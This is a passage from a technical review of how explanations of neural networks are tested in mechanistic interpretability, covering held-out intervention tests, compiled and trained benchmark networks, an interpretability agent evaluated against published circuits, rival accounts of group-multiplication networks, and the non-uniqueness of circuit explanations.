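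To get a test that could fail, McCann used the effects in one network to predict the effects in four others, trained from different random starting weights. He first matched their heads and coordinates as closely as he could. The correlations, over ten components, were between 0.52 and 0.69, so all four predictions failed. He attributes such mismatches to his main finding, that separately trained networks compute the same function in coordinates that are randomly rotated relative to one another. But a rotation alone would not change the effect of removing a whole head, so either the networks also divide the computation differently among their heads or the matching was imperfect. The failure shows that the near-perfect correlations within one network were weak evidence for the account of that network, though the account may still be right, because another network may solve the task in another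 way.

A researcher can check for circularity by asking what would have happened if the explanation were false. If swapping the labels on two heads leaves every prediction unchanged, the predictions do not test the labels.

### Tables of effects and compact descriptions

A prediction that could have failed may still come from a rule that explains nothing. For example, a rule could give the battery in the box a weight of 2, wires *a* and *b* a weight of 1 each, and wire *c* a weight of 0, and predict that the bell rings whenever the remaining parts have a total weight of at least 3. This rule is right for all 16 possible combinations of parts, including those with both *a* and *b* removed. But the weights don't describe what each part does, and they are partly arbitrary, since the rule would work just as well with a weight of 5 for the battery and a threshold of 6.

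The rule is at least short. A researcher who had tried all 16 combinations could instead store the results in a table and look them up. Such a table is impossible for a large system, since the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have more than 10⁴³ subsets. But she could keep a copy of the network and run each intervention on it, which would predict every result perfectly without explaining how the network works.

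*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) tries to exclude such solutions by limiting how much the researcher can store. Keerthana Gurushankar and Pulkit Grover start from Lazebnik's idea that someone who understands a radio can fix it. They let the researcher study a system completely, then require her to write a program of at most *M* bits. The program receives a goal, which is a set of acceptable ways for the system to turn inputs into outputs. It must return the smallest set of interventions that achieves the goal, or report that no set of at most *L* interventions does. It may try out up to *Q* sets of interventions first. An intervention changes what one node computes at one moment, so the program can do more than remove parts.

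In one example, a message travels along the diagonal of an *N* × *N* grid, and the goal is to deliver it to another node. A table would need an entry for each of the *N*² destinations. Someone who has noticed the diagonal needs only a short rule: start at the destination, step straight towards the diagonal, and change the nodes on the way. The memory needed for this rule grows only with the logarithm of *N*.

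Another example is a network that computes a Fourier transform in layers, where each node influences two nodes in the next layer, four in the one after that, and so on. Suppose the goal is to change exactly four particular outputs with one intervention. Because influence doubles at each layer, the program goes back two layers from one of those outputs and tries the node there. If that node doesn't work, no single intervention will. If the goal is to change exactly three outputs, the program can reject it immediately because three is not a power of two.

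These programs are short because they use how the systems are organised, as one would hope an explanation would. The memory limit is much less effective when there are few goals. In a third example, a small communication network has only three goals, each achieved by changing a different link. The accepted program may be just a lookup table of the three answers. The definition works as intended only when there are far more possible goals than *M* bits could list.

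The choice of goals matters too, because an incorrect explanation can be enough to achieve some of them. Suppose someone wants to silence the bell in our box and keep the lamp lit. Under the additive rule, the only option is to remove *p*, which also puts out the lamp. The correct account leads to the right answer, removing *a* and *b*, but so does the rule with weights and a threshold. If the goal is instead to make the lamp flash while the bell rings steadily, the rule with weights doesn't help, but someone who knows that *c* carries current to the lamp can make *c* conduct intermittently.

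Gurushankar and Grover also proved that no program can solve their problem for every system whose nodes can take infinitely many values. The problem is solvable in principle when each node has finitely many possible values, as in any network running on a real computer, though the search may still take impractically long. They could think of no practical reason to look for the smallest intervention in an artificial network, whereas in a brain each extra location may mean more surgery. For interpretability, the definition is therefore more useful as a test than as a goal. The test requires the researcher to work backwards from a desired behaviour to an intervention, which is harder to do from a record of past results than predicting the effect of an intervention someone else has proposed.

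### A protocol for held-out tests

Researchers could combine the best of these precautions in a single test. A researcher with an explanation of the indirect-object circuit would first agree with a colleague on which sentence types, components and replacement values it should cover. They might allow only values that a component takes on some ordinary input, so that the colleague can't defeat the explanation with an activation that would break any network. She would then write the explanation down in enough detail for the colleague to calculate its predictions without asking her, so that she can't reinterpret a label after seeing the result.

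The colleague chooses the interventions. Some should use unfamiliar sentences, some should change known heads in new ways, and some should combine changes she has only made separately. Many should come from cases where her explanation and a simpler rival predict different results, such as the pair *a* and *b* in the bell example. She records a prediction for each intervention as a number, such as the expected logit difference, and he stores a dated copy before anyone runs the tests.

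They also need simple baselines to compare with her predictions. One should know only each component's layer and the size of its output, because large disturbances in sensitive places do damage whatever the component computes. Another should add up the effects of single interventions. They fit both baselines to the data she used to build the explanation, and calculate

improvement = 1 − (average error of the explanation / average error of the baseline).

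Suppose a researcher's predictions of the logit difference are off by 0.3 on average, while the baseline that uses size and layer is off by 0.9 and the additive baseline by 0.4. Her error is 67 per cent lower than the first baseline's but only 25 per cent lower than the second's. Most of her accuracy would then come from knowing each head's individual effect rather than how the heads work together. She should calculate the improvement separately for new inputs, new interventions and new combinations, since an average could hide a complete failure on one of them.

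If the researcher and her colleague want to stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough, they can use a confidence sequence. If she tests several versions of her explanation, they should divide the permitted risk of error among the versions, because the best one may have done well by luck. Once she has seen the results, these interventions no longer count as held-out, so if she revises the explanation to fit the results, her colleague has to choose new interventions.

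## Checking explanations against a known or published answer

Jonas and Kording could mark each method right or wrong because engineers had designed the 6502 processor. Nobody designs the mechanism of a trained network, so researchers have no known answer to check an explanation against, even when its predictions keep succeeding. Some researchers therefore test their methods on networks they have built to have a known mechanism. Others treat a published explanation of an ordinary network as the right answer and check whether a new method produces the same one. A built-in mechanism is a more reliable answer than a published explanation, but networks built this way are unusual.

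### Programs compiled into transformers

Miller and colleagues knew the circuit of their tiny transformer because a compiler had produced it. The compiler, *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training. The program is written in RASP, a language with two main kinds of operation. One changes the value at each position separately, and Tracr turns it into an MLP. The other chooses which positions to look at and averages the values there, and Tracr turns it into an attention head. Tracr then arranges these pieces in layers and gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.

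One of the programs sorts numbers by counting, for each number, how many others are smaller, then moving the number to the place given by that count. Given 4, 2, 3, 1, the counts are 3, 1, 2 and 0, so 4 goes to the last place and 1 to the first. In the compiled network, an attention layer and an MLP do the counting, and a second attention layer does the moving. If an interpretability method attributed insertion or merging to this network, anyone could use the program to show that the explanation was wrong.

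Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze the network's weights and trained only a single compression matrix, so that the compressed network would match the original's final output and the output of every layer.

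The sorting network stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The original network used a separate dimension for each possible destination, while the compressed one seemed to store the destination as a single number along one dimension. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the network exactly, even though training had rewarded it for keeping the old mechanism. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as a "minimum bar" for a method.

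### Training a network to contain a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found a way to get more natural weights and still know the circuit. They start with a simple model, usually a compiled program, and assign each of its parts to a component of a new transformer. They then train the transformer to meet three requirements:

- It gives the right output.
- It gives the same output as the simple model after matched swaps.
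- Its output does not change when they replace a component outside the circuit with its value on another input.

An earlier training method had only the first two requirements. Suppose the simple model computes 3*x* + 2, and one component of the transformer does the same. Two other components add *x* and −*x*, which cancel. Swapping in the first component's value from another input always gives the expected answer, so the network passes. But if the input is 1 and we swap in the value that the *x* component has for an input of 5, the output changes from 5 to 9. The third requirement rules this out. When Gupta and colleagues left it out, components outside the intended circuit often had large effects on the output.

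Of the collection's 86 networks, 85 come from compiled programs and one comes from a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. In the main set of 16, training continued until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example. Tests with mean ablation also supported the circuits, but under zero ablation some components outside them mattered. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the intended circuits may not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The training stops outside components from passing on information about the input, but they can still add a constant that the rest of the network depends on.

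Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main networks to compare five methods that rank the connections in a network by importance. They scored each ranking by the chance that it places a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average. ACDC, which patches connections and discards those that make little difference, gave the best results. It clearly beat subnetwork probing (*p* ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison that relied largely on published circuits had not shown which was better. Attribution patching did poorly, but a version with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

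Gupta and colleagues regard these small networks as an easy test, so they think a method that fails on them should not be trusted on a large model. But they also found that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap succeeded. Small gradients would handicap attribution patching, which relies on gradients, so the method might work better on an ordinary network.

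Success on these networks may not carry over to language models either. Each network performs one small task, so a method never has to separate one circuit from many others, as it would in a language model. Training also penalised any influence from outside the circuit, which gave each circuit a sharp boundary. Ordinary training has no such penalty, and GPT-2 small has backup heads that contribute little until other components fail.

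### A benchmark with one known circuit

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) covers both situations. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested circuit-finding methods on four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. They also trained a fifth network, as in InterpBench, to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task.

Nobody knows the true circuits of the four ordinary models, so Mueller and colleagues used circuit scores for those. To avoid depending on one circuit size, they had each method produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them. If *f*(*k*) is the circuit score when the circuit contains a share *k* of the connections, their two measures are

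performance ratio = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*

circuit–model distance = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The first rewards circuits that do the task well, and the second rewards circuits that behave like the full model. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers might score 1.3, because nothing holds back the right name. That raises the performance ratio but adds to the distance, so the distance suits a researcher who wants the whole mechanism.

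The next table compares some of the methods on the indirect-object task. The middle column gives the ranking score on the known circuit (higher is better), and the last column gives the distance for GPT-2 small (lower is better).

| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
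| Attribution patching towards the mean | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Exact patching had the best distance on GPT-2 small but did worse than random on the network with a known circuit. Attribution patching towards the mean was among the best at finding the known circuit, but its distance on GPT-2 small was about ten times that of ordinary attribution patching. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it was so slow. It also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

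The two columns come from different networks, so they don't prove that the distance is misleading. The distance also favours methods that patch from the same altered sentences as the final test, and attribution patching towards the mean doesn't patch from those sentences. There is also only one network with a known circuit. But a researcher who saw only the GPT-2 column would not have known that exact patching could rank a true circuit so badly.

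The benchmark's second part tests how well methods find where a model stores a particular variable. Mueller and colleagues write down an algorithm that the model might use, and score each method by interchange-intervention accuracy. In one task, the variable is the digit carried from the ones column in addition. While the model adds 17 and 25, the researcher replaces what she believes is the carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0. If she has found the right place, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

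No method did well on this task. The best reached 65 per cent on Llama, at its best layer, and Mueller and colleagues judged the results on Google's Gemma-2 to be at chance. Such a result would count against the methods if the networks were compiled, but the team acknowledges that these models may have no carry variable at all, or may store it in a non-linear form that the methods can't find.

Other variables were easier to find. When Llama answered multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, the task was to find where it stored the position of the right option. At its best layer, DAS reached 91 per cent. Selecting individual neurons reached 73 per cent, and swapping the whole activation vector reached 68 per cent. Selecting features of a sparse autoencoder was slightly worse than either, at 65 per cent. DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the proposed algorithm,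 but the comparison between neurons and features is fair. It is evidence against these features being better units than neurons, at least for variables that a researcher can name in advance.

### Published explanations as the answer key

Using published circuits avoids the need for artificial networks and has become a convenient way to test AI agents that do interpretability research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent from Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model, and investigated whether its good results were meaningful.

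The team gave the agent six published circuits of 8 to 64 components. Two were for the indirect-object task, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The others were for comparing numbers, completing acronyms, recalling the colours of objects and keeping track of what is in which box. The team told the agent which components belonged to each circuit, and the agent had to work out their roles. For every component, it proposed hypotheses, chose experiments such as activation patching, and revised the hypotheses based on the results. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and OpenAI's GPT-5 judged which of the published roles each description matched.

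For comparison, the team gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results for each component and had it write a description in one pass. The agent used its tools about 14 times per component, but the two systems got similar scores. Both came fairly close to the published explanations without fully matching them.

This could mean that the extra experiments were useless, or that the score could not measure what they added. The agent did things that the one-pass system could not, such as checking whether a head that seemed to respond to giving also worked in a sentence where one person "talked to" another. This check would reveal a description that was too narrow, but the judge compared only the final descriptions.

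A more basic problem was that Claude had memorised one of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small without giving it any data, it listed the heads by number and gave their roles, though it mistakenly included two duplicate-token heads that are not in the published group. The team could easily have missed that it had memorised the circuit, because during the analysis it never mentioned that it recognised the task and mostly used its own wording. For the box-tracking task, it showed no sign of having memorised the circuit but still guessed a similar algorithm.

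The team tested whether Claude was relying on memory by mixing the experimental results with a shuffled copy of them. Both systems did much worse once the shuffled copy made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, so they must have been using the data. At lower levels of noise, their scores barely fell. Claude may have identified the real results despite the noise, or it may have relied on memory where the data were unclear. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

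The published answers were not always right either. An earlier study had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent did not consistently find that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of general text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. The label may still be reasonable for the sentences in the original study, but it was wrong in most of the cases they checked. They found similar exceptions among the heads that were supposed to fetch the contents of a box. An agent that notices such a mistake gets a lower score because its explanation differs from the published one.

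### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no answer key. If two heads have the same role, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model. They make two exchanges for each pair of heads. One swaps the query and key weights, which determine where each head attends, and the other swaps the value and output weights, which determine what it writes. They measure how far each exchange moves the model's next-token probabilities, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon distance, and average the two:

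distance between heads = ½ (effect of swapping where they attend + effect of swapping what they write).

They then score how well a proposed grouping fits these distances. If a head's average distance is *a* to the others in its own group and *b* to the nearest other group, its silhouette score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

A head with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2 scores 0.5. A negative score means the head is more like the members of another group. The table shows the average score for each way of grouping the heads. The last two columns are also averages over repeated runs.

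| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups score higher than the random ones every time, so they reflect something real about the models. In GPT-2 small, for example, name mover 10.0 is closer to the other name movers than to the heads in other groups. But their scores are low for a measure that goes up to 1, and those for coloured objects are barely above zero.

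Groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to agree better with the published ones in four of the five circuits. The exception was Pythia-160M, where the rank correlation was only 0.03. That circuit contains the doubtful previous-token head, so an error in the published grouping may partly explain the low correlation, although the team did not test this.

The swap test checks whether heads share a role, but not what the role is. If a researcher grouped the name movers correctly but called them verb movers, the score would stay the same. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also seem interchangeable whatever they compute, because swapping them changes almost nothing. And two heads could have the same role but read and write different directions because the components they connect to differ, so the test would wrongly separate them. Haklay and colleagues present the test as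 a proof of concept.

### Rival accounts of group multiplication

The correction to head 2.6 was small, but later researchers have sometimes revised a whole account, even when the network was tiny and its task completely understood. In one case, the network receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Mathematicians call a set with an operation like this a group, and the operation group multiplication.

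Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained such networks in terms of matrices. Each rearrangement has a matching matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. Chughtai and colleagues found that each neuron's weights fit a single family of these matrices. They concluded that the network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and compares the product with every candidate answer.

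Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and concluded that the network works by elimination. They found that each neuron responds the same way to large sets of rearrangements. A typical neuron is inactive when the combined rearrangement moves, say, object 2 to place 4. When it is active, it raises the scores of the candidates that don't make that move. With enough neurons, the right answer gets the highest score.

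In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both observations about the neurons were correct in every network they examined. But neither account fully explained how the neurons combine to produce the answer. The matrix account left out how the neurons carry out the multiplication, and the elimination account was consistent with many possible weights, including some that would give wrong answers.

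Stander and colleagues had already tested the elimination account by intervening on their network, and the results were consistent with it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues made the same interventions on a network for which the account could not be true, and the results were again consistent with it. The test would therefore have supported the account whether or not it was right.

They propose a third account that includes both observations. For rearrangements of five objects, the most common version uses five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each rearrangement moves these points onto one another, just as it moves the objects. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points (*b*, *b*′). For inputs *x* and *y*, the score of a candidate *z* is

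−Σ (*b*·*Mb*′) × max(0, *a*·*b* − *a*·*b*′),

with the sum running over all the pairs. Here *a* is a fixed vector, and *M* is the matrix for *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹, the rearrangement that is left after undoing *x* and *y* on either side of *z*. If *z* is the right answer, nothing is left and *M* moves no points.

Suppose every point is at distance 1 from the centre. Then *b*·*Mb*′ is 1 when *M* moves *b*′ onto *b*, and −¼ otherwise. For the right answer, this product is 1 only when *b* and *b*′ are the same point, and the second factor is then zero. All the other pairs add to the score or leave it unchanged. For a wrong answer, *M* moves some points onto others, so some pairs with a positive second factor subtract from the score. The right answer therefore always scores highest, as long as *a* distinguishes all five points.

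### Proving a performance guarantee

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues compared the accounts by trying to turn each one into a proof that the network is accurate. The proof starts with an idealised network that follows the account exactly. For each input, a program calculates how far the idealised network scores the right answer above the highest-scoring wrong answer, and an upper limit on how much the real network could reduce that lead. If the lead is 5 and the limit is 3, the real network must be right. If the limit is 6, the proof fails for that input, even though the network may still give the right answer.

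Anyone can prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on every input, without understanding how it works. A good account should make the proof shorter. In the account with five points, the scores depend only on *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹, so the correct answer in the idealised network leads by the same margin on every input, and the program needs to run that network on only one. The table gives averages over 100 networks trained from different random starting weights.

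| Basis of the proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Elimination | 0% | not given |
| Points and pairs | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The average guarantee was 50.4 per cent, but it was close to 100 per cent for roughly half of the networks and zero for most of the others. The team found that many of the failing networks did not fit its explanation, because *a* was not the same for every pair or because some pairs were missing. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. The test therefore revealed a gap in the explanation that the earlier observations about single neurons could not have revealed, because those observations held in all 100 networks.

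The zero for the elimination account is only weak evidence against it, because turning an informal explanation into a proof requires judgement, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues accept that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. They therefore treat a strong guarantee as good evidence for an account and a weak one as poor evidence against it. They think the reverse is true of causal interventions in this setting.

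The new account also explains why networks learn one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size, a puzzle Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. The smallest suitable set of points has five members for the first family and ten for the second, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. More generally, the number of points predicts which families networks learn more often, and the size of the matrices does not. This is useful support because the account was not built to explain the pattern. But even the best guarantees cover only networks with one hidden layer and a short list of possible inputs. Nobody can try every input to a language model, and nobody has yet written down an idealised version of one.

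### Induction heads and learning from examples

When a text contains "A B" and later "A", induction heads attend to "B" and raise its score. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) makes the much broader claim that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, meaning a model's ability to use earlier text to improve later predictions.

The evidence was strongest for small models without MLPs, where removing induction heads damaged in-context learning. In larger models, whose weights were too complicated to analyse in the same way, Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their copying behaviour. The evidence for their wider role in in-context learning in these models was mainly correlational. Lindner and colleagues note that even for the small models, the team behind causal scrubbing found that the original hypothesis needed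 changes before it could adequately explain in-context learning.

Researchers found a rival to induction heads in prompts that contain several examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals. Some attention heads carry a function vector, a compact signal about which task the examples demonstrate. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the most important of these heads attend to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would. But several of them do not show the induction pattern on random repeated tokens. Someone who looked only at prompts with examples could easily mistake them for induction heads.

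*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in language models including GPT-2 and Pythia, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. They found that the two kinds of head are distinct but correlated. In ablations, performance on prompts with examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models.

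The correlation helps explain why the earlier claim could look so strong. If some heads score highly on both measures, removing the top induction heads also removes some function-vector heads, and the resulting damage appears to show that induction heads matter. A fair comparison has to separate the two sets. Olsson and colleagues also mostly measured how much a model's predictions improve over the course of a text, rather than its accuracy on a task with examples. Induction heads may contribute more to the first ability than to the second.

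### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find where a language model stores facts. They gave a model a prompt about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower and added noise to the tokens that name it, so the model no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations one place at a time. The answer recovered strongly when they restored MLP outputs in the middle layers at the last token of the name. They also edited the weights of a middle-layer MLP, which made the model state a different fact.

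The two results seemed to confirm each other, but the argument lacked a comparison with edits in other layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues edited facts at different layers and checked whether the edits worked better where causal tracing had found the strongest effects. For replacing one fact with another, causal tracing didn't help in choosing which layer to edit. They also tried other kinds of editing, such as erasing a fact. In one of these, success was related to the tracing results, but the choice of layer alone predicted success far better.

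This shows that a successful edit is poor evidence for where information passes in an ordinary run, because edits elsewhere can succeed too. Causal tracing may still be right about the location. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a changed MLP can supply "Rome" even if the model normally gets "Paris" from somewhere else. Makelov and colleagues connect the puzzle to their work on misleading directions. They say an edit to an MLP can have much the same effect as patching along one of those directions, and so change the answer by a route that the model does not normally use.

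## Rival explanations and the right level of description

If one researcher claims that a model gets a fact from an MLP in layer 6 and another claims it gets the fact from layer 20, their explanations conflict, and at least one is wrong or incomplete. But explanations can differ and all be right if they describe the system at different levels of analysis, such as Marr's. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), He, Achterberg and colleagues expect such explanations to fit together and treat a mismatch between levels as a reason to investigate further.

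### Forcing a carry in an adder

Both situations arise with a four-bit binary adder. The table shows how it adds 5 and 6. Each column is worth twice as much as the one to its right.

| | Bit 3 (8) | Bit 2 (4) | Bit 1 (2) | Bit 0 (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carry in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum: 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry in, with bit 1 forced | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
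| Sum: 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An engineer can describe this adder as four modules in a row. Each module adds two input bits and a carry, outputs one bit of the sum and passes any carry to the next module. Suppose she intervenes to change the carry into bit 1 from 0 to 1. That carry adds 2 to the sum, so she correctly predicts that the answer will rise from 11 to 13.

She can make this prediction without knowing about the transistors, and it holds for every correct adder that passes its carries along in this way, including one made of relays. She could also predict 13 from a complete list of the transistors, but only for one design, and only after simulating all of them. She can't predict anything about the sum from a record of the chip's clock rhythm, because the clock ticks the same way whatever the numbers are. If one transistor burns out, though, she may be able to predict the fault from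 the list of transistors when she can't from the description in modules.

Many fast adders use carry lookahead, which works out all the carries at once from the input bits instead of passing them from one module to the next. If the engineer forces the wire that brings the carry to bit 1 in such an adder, only that bit changes, and the answer is 9. "Each module passes its carry to the next" and "a separate circuit works out all the carries" are therefore rival accounts at the same level. They predict the same sum for every pair of numbers, but at most one of them is true of a given chip, and forcing the carry shows which. The list of transistors doesn't compete with either account, because it is consistent with whichever one is true.

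### Counting the explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted rival explanations at a single level of description. They trained tiny networks to compute logic gates. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to specify which part of the network performs the computation and which simpler gates that part computes. The network is small enough for a program to try every possible circuit.

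The team tested two common ways of finding an explanation. One starts with circuits. The program removed everything outside each candidate circuit, kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly, and looked for logic gates that matched their neurons' activations. The other starts with an algorithm and uses interchange interventions to find neurons that behave like its variables. The team tried this with two algorithms.

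| What the program tested | Number that passed perfectly |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR on their own | 85 |
| Ways of assigning logic gates to the neurons in those circuits | 45,543 |
| Ways of matching the two algorithms to neurons under interchange interventions | 159 |

Each circuit had about 536 interpretations on average, and both algorithms had perfect matches in the same network.

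A smaller example shows how such ties can arise. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, *h*₁ = *x* + *y* and *h*₂ = max(0, 2*x* + 2*y* − 1), and outputs 1 when 3*h*₁ − 2*h*₂ is more than ½.

| Inputs | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | 3*h*₁ − 2*h*₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Both neurons have a low, a middle and a high value. A neuron computes OR if we count its middle value as "on", and AND if we count it as "off". XOR means "OR but not AND", so we can label *h*₁ as OR and *h*₂ as AND, or the reverse. Both labellings fit every activation and give the right answers.

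An interchange intervention distinguishes the account in which *h*₁ computes OR from the one in which it computes AND. We run the network on 0 and 0, but give *h*₁ the value it has on 0 and 1. The total becomes 3, so the answer changes to 1. The OR account predicts this change, whereas the AND account predicts that the answer stays at 0, because AND is 0 for both pairs of inputs. The OR account also predicts the result of every other swap in this network.

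The largest number in Méloux and colleagues' results, 45,543 interpretations, therefore needs some caution. These interpretations only had to fit activations, as both labellings did before the swap, and interventions might have eliminated many of them. The program also counted two circuits separately even when they differed by only one connection. The 159 matches are more troubling because they had already passed the interventions. Some of them place the same algorithm in different neurons, which matters less to someone who only wants to know the algorithm, but the matches also left the choice between the two algorithms open.

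Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The team skipped the densest circuits to save time, so the true numbers for circuits are higher.

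Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for explaining language models, which use the same weights for many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models has to show why.

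They don't insist that an explanation be unique. Several explanations may serve equally well for someone who only wants to predict or control a network. If the goal is to understand it, they suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out. Preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They also consider that no test may ever leave just one explanation. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that start from different basic quantities and make identical predictions.

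This comparison may be too pessimistic. Researchers can change any activation in a network, and accounts that assign different functions to the same neuron will usually predict different results for some change. If two accounts predict the same result for every possible change to every component, it is not obvious that they differ at all.

### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

A researcher who finds one explanation that passes her tests relies on identification assumptions to exclude the others. These are conditions under which the evidence supports one causal claim rather than its rivals. Activation patching, for example, relies on the assumption that the patch does not work through a normally unused route, which Makelov and colleagues showed can be false. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked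 whether papers state these assumptions.

A single coder first examined ten well-known papers, including the one on the indirect-object circuit. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed such assumptions in part, and four stated none. Three partially tested how sensitive their conclusions were to an assumption. Five offered a score, such as a circuit score, as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three more did so with some caveats. The only two that clearly separated the score from the assumptions were critiques of existing methods.

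Two people then coded 30 papers, using only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. They again recorded no sections on assumptions. Between 19 and 26 papers used a score in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. By the stricter count, this included all six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction, but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about misleading patches have made researchers in that area more careful.

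The zero out of 30 in the larger sample is much weaker evidence than the zero out of ten, because an abstract rarely reveals whether a paper has a section on assumptions. The coders also agreed only 57 per cent of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, which is not far above chance. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and say that the results do not estimate how common the problem is. They also unfairly criticise Wang and colleagues for not engaging with a concern that Makelov and colleagues published later.

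Lin and Liu's recommendation does not depend on the exact numbers. They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if an assumption were false. An engineer who forced the carry in a lookahead adder and got 9 might conclude that the chip never carries. If she had written down her assumption that later bits get their carries through the wire she forced, she would have known what to check. Lin and Liu accept that such lists could become a formality, and want reviewers to look for assumptions that a result could contradict.

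### Causes that are neither too specific nor too general

Researchers who agree on all the facts still have to choose how much detail to include in an explanation. The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed in *Mental Causation* (1992) that a cause should be proportional to its effect. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck only at red things is shown a scarlet triangle and pecks. The proportional cause is that the triangle was red. "It was scarlet" is too specific, because she would have pecked at crimson too, and "it was coloured" is too general, because she would have ignored blue.

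Woodward restated this idea in terms of interventions in *Causation in Biology* (2010). A good description of a cause specifies when the effect would have been different, and leaves out distinctions that make no difference to it. In the adder, the carry determines whether the answer is 11 or 13. The exact voltage on the wire is too specific, since any voltage within a certain range counts as a 1. "Someone interfered with the adder" is too general, since most interference would not produce 13.

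Woodward later added a testable condition. Once the carry is fixed, further changes to the voltage within the permitted range should not affect the answer. Causal scrubbing does much the same test when it replaces an activation with another that has the same value in the simpler model. The result depends on which effect the researcher wants to explain, since the exact voltage affects how much heat the chip gives off but not the sum.

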